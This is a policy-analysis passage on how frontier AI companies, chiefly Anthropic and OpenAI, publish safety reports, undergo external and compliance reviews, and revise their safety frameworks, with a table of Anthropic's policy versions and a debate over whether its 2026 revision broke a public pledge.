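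The review appeared on 20 October, 67 days after the report and 97 days after the date the report covered. Mowshowitz estimated about two months between model releases, so reviews this slow will often appear after a newer model is out. They come too late to influence the decision they examine, though they can improve the next one.

METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than it had in its earlier reviews. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026 and wants periodic assessments like it across the industry. Published ratings, such as the 2025 scores for 12 developers' frameworks, are less informative about particular releases because they are based on the companies' written rules.

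Compliance reviews, such as the yearly one Anthropic's policy requires, check only whether a company followed its own procedures. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that some tests lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, and that one set of tests was not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. But the missing techniques were more worrying than the three-day delay it found in the same review, because weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe.

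### Late and missing reports

Outsiders can't check a record that the company has not published. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report because the company did not consider it a frontier model. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later.

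If a model is weaker than those already on sale, it may not need a long report, but the developer should publish a short explanation of why the earlier assessment still applies. Calling a release "experimental" is a poor reason to delay reporting if the public can already use the model.

California's reporting rule should make gaps like Google's less common, but a company can still argue that a particular model falls outside the law.

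### How Anthropic changed its own gate

Companies can also reopen the rules they use to approve models. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, with some changes making it stricter and others loosening it.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; arguments about a model's abilities replaced tests fixed in advance | Looser |
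| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests early | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Ended the pledge not to proceed without adequate safeguards; added Risk Reports and public safety goals | Looser on release, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; confirmed the freedom to pause | Mostly clarification |
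| 3.2, April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand external reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Disclosure of all redactions; fewer staff entitled to the unredacted report | Mixed |

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as over a threshold, and apply a particular set of safeguards, unless it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced this rule with a more flexible requirement to argue for safety, citing the danger that a careful company would fall behind if it paused alone. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds and dropped cyberattacks, which it had previously listed for continuing assessment.

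Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required extra security and a written case about misalignment for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a much higher one for automated research. Anthropic kept part of the old requirement, because its Risk Reports must now address misalignment in every model they cover.

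The two executives who make Anthropic's release decisions also propose changes to the rules for those decisions, but the board must approve any changes.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz argues that version 3.0 broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He considers the new policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a strong argument and can change the policy at any time. He also objects that "there is no pre-deployment gate mechanism here". Forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom he cites, thinks voluntary self-governance will have largely failed if Anthropic, while in the lead, does not meet the standards it recommends to others.

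The complaint about the gate is slightly too strong, because the Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve relevant deployments and can refuse. But the policy sets few conditions that a model must meet before approval, so the gate depends much more on the officer's judgement.

Anthropic's main defence is that it always intended to revise the policy, and it presented version 3.0 as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues that the new version keeps the policy's original purposes, which include pushing the company to reduce risk and testing practices that others could adopt. Risk Reports cannot automatically block a release, and he sees this as an advantage because their writers have less reason to hide bad news.

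Some evidence supports Karnofsky's argument about candour. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed the eleven months without biological filters and corrected its earlier rating. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the Risk Reports, but after reading this one he wrote that he had been wrong and that the company was revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose.

However, more disclosure does not replace the old pledge. Anthropic had called it a "public commitment", and people who took jobs or supported the company because of it could reasonably expect more than a plan. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before less careful rivals had tested it, so people could no longer rely on it when it would have mattered most. The change may also matter outside the company, since GovAI describes frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

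### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 revision drew similar complaints. Goldman and Kahn reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, when previously it would release nothing above "medium". This overstates the change, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a model with high-risk abilities if tests showed that safeguards had lowered its score to "medium". The new policy replaced that score with a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is harder for an outsider to check.

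Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall that the company had updated its framework, but criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Other experts praised the framework's clearer risk categories. The framework also no longer covered persuasion, and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their models came closer to posing it.

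OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on changes to the Preparedness Framework, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The legal department oversees revisions to the newer Frontier Governance Framework. The Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish company receive material changes "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes those changes with its reasons within 30 days. The framework does not require either body to approve a change before it takes effect.

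### How to tell learning from loosening

A company is learning from experience if it changes a rule because new evidence shows that the rule measures the wrong thing, and it is loosening the rule if the change's main effect is to allow something the old version would have prevented. The same change can do both, so the company's explanation is not enough to judge the change.

The most useful check is to apply the old and new rules to the same models and publish any differences. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons shows why, because it changed in two opposing ways. In February, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. In May, Anthropic raised the bar to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, but lowered the damage a weapon would have to threaten from far worse than Covid to comparable with it.

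In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced teams with such weapons. By August, it thought its models might give relevant attackers significant help. It concluded that they did not meet the new threshold, but they might have met the old one. Publishing the results against both thresholds would have let readers see whether the revision changed the conclusion.

Anthropic doubled its testing interval in 2024 after finding that the shorter one led to rushed tests. Its own review supports this explanation, since it found that the tests had left out some techniques. The company had also missed a deadline before the change, so the longer interval can look like a loosening of the rules. The evidence supports making a change but doesn't prove that Anthropic chose the best one, because it could have kept the deadline and hired more testers.

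Later events can also help explain why a threshold was revised. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in April and July 2026, then determined in November that it had met the threshold. This makes it more plausible that the revisions were meant to define a difficult concept properly rather than to avoid ever crossing the threshold.

To reduce the temptation to loosen a rule for a particular release, a company could apply the looser version only to models whose training begins after the change. If the old rule had a serious mistake, the board could exempt one model already in training, publish the reason and name the people who approved the exemption.
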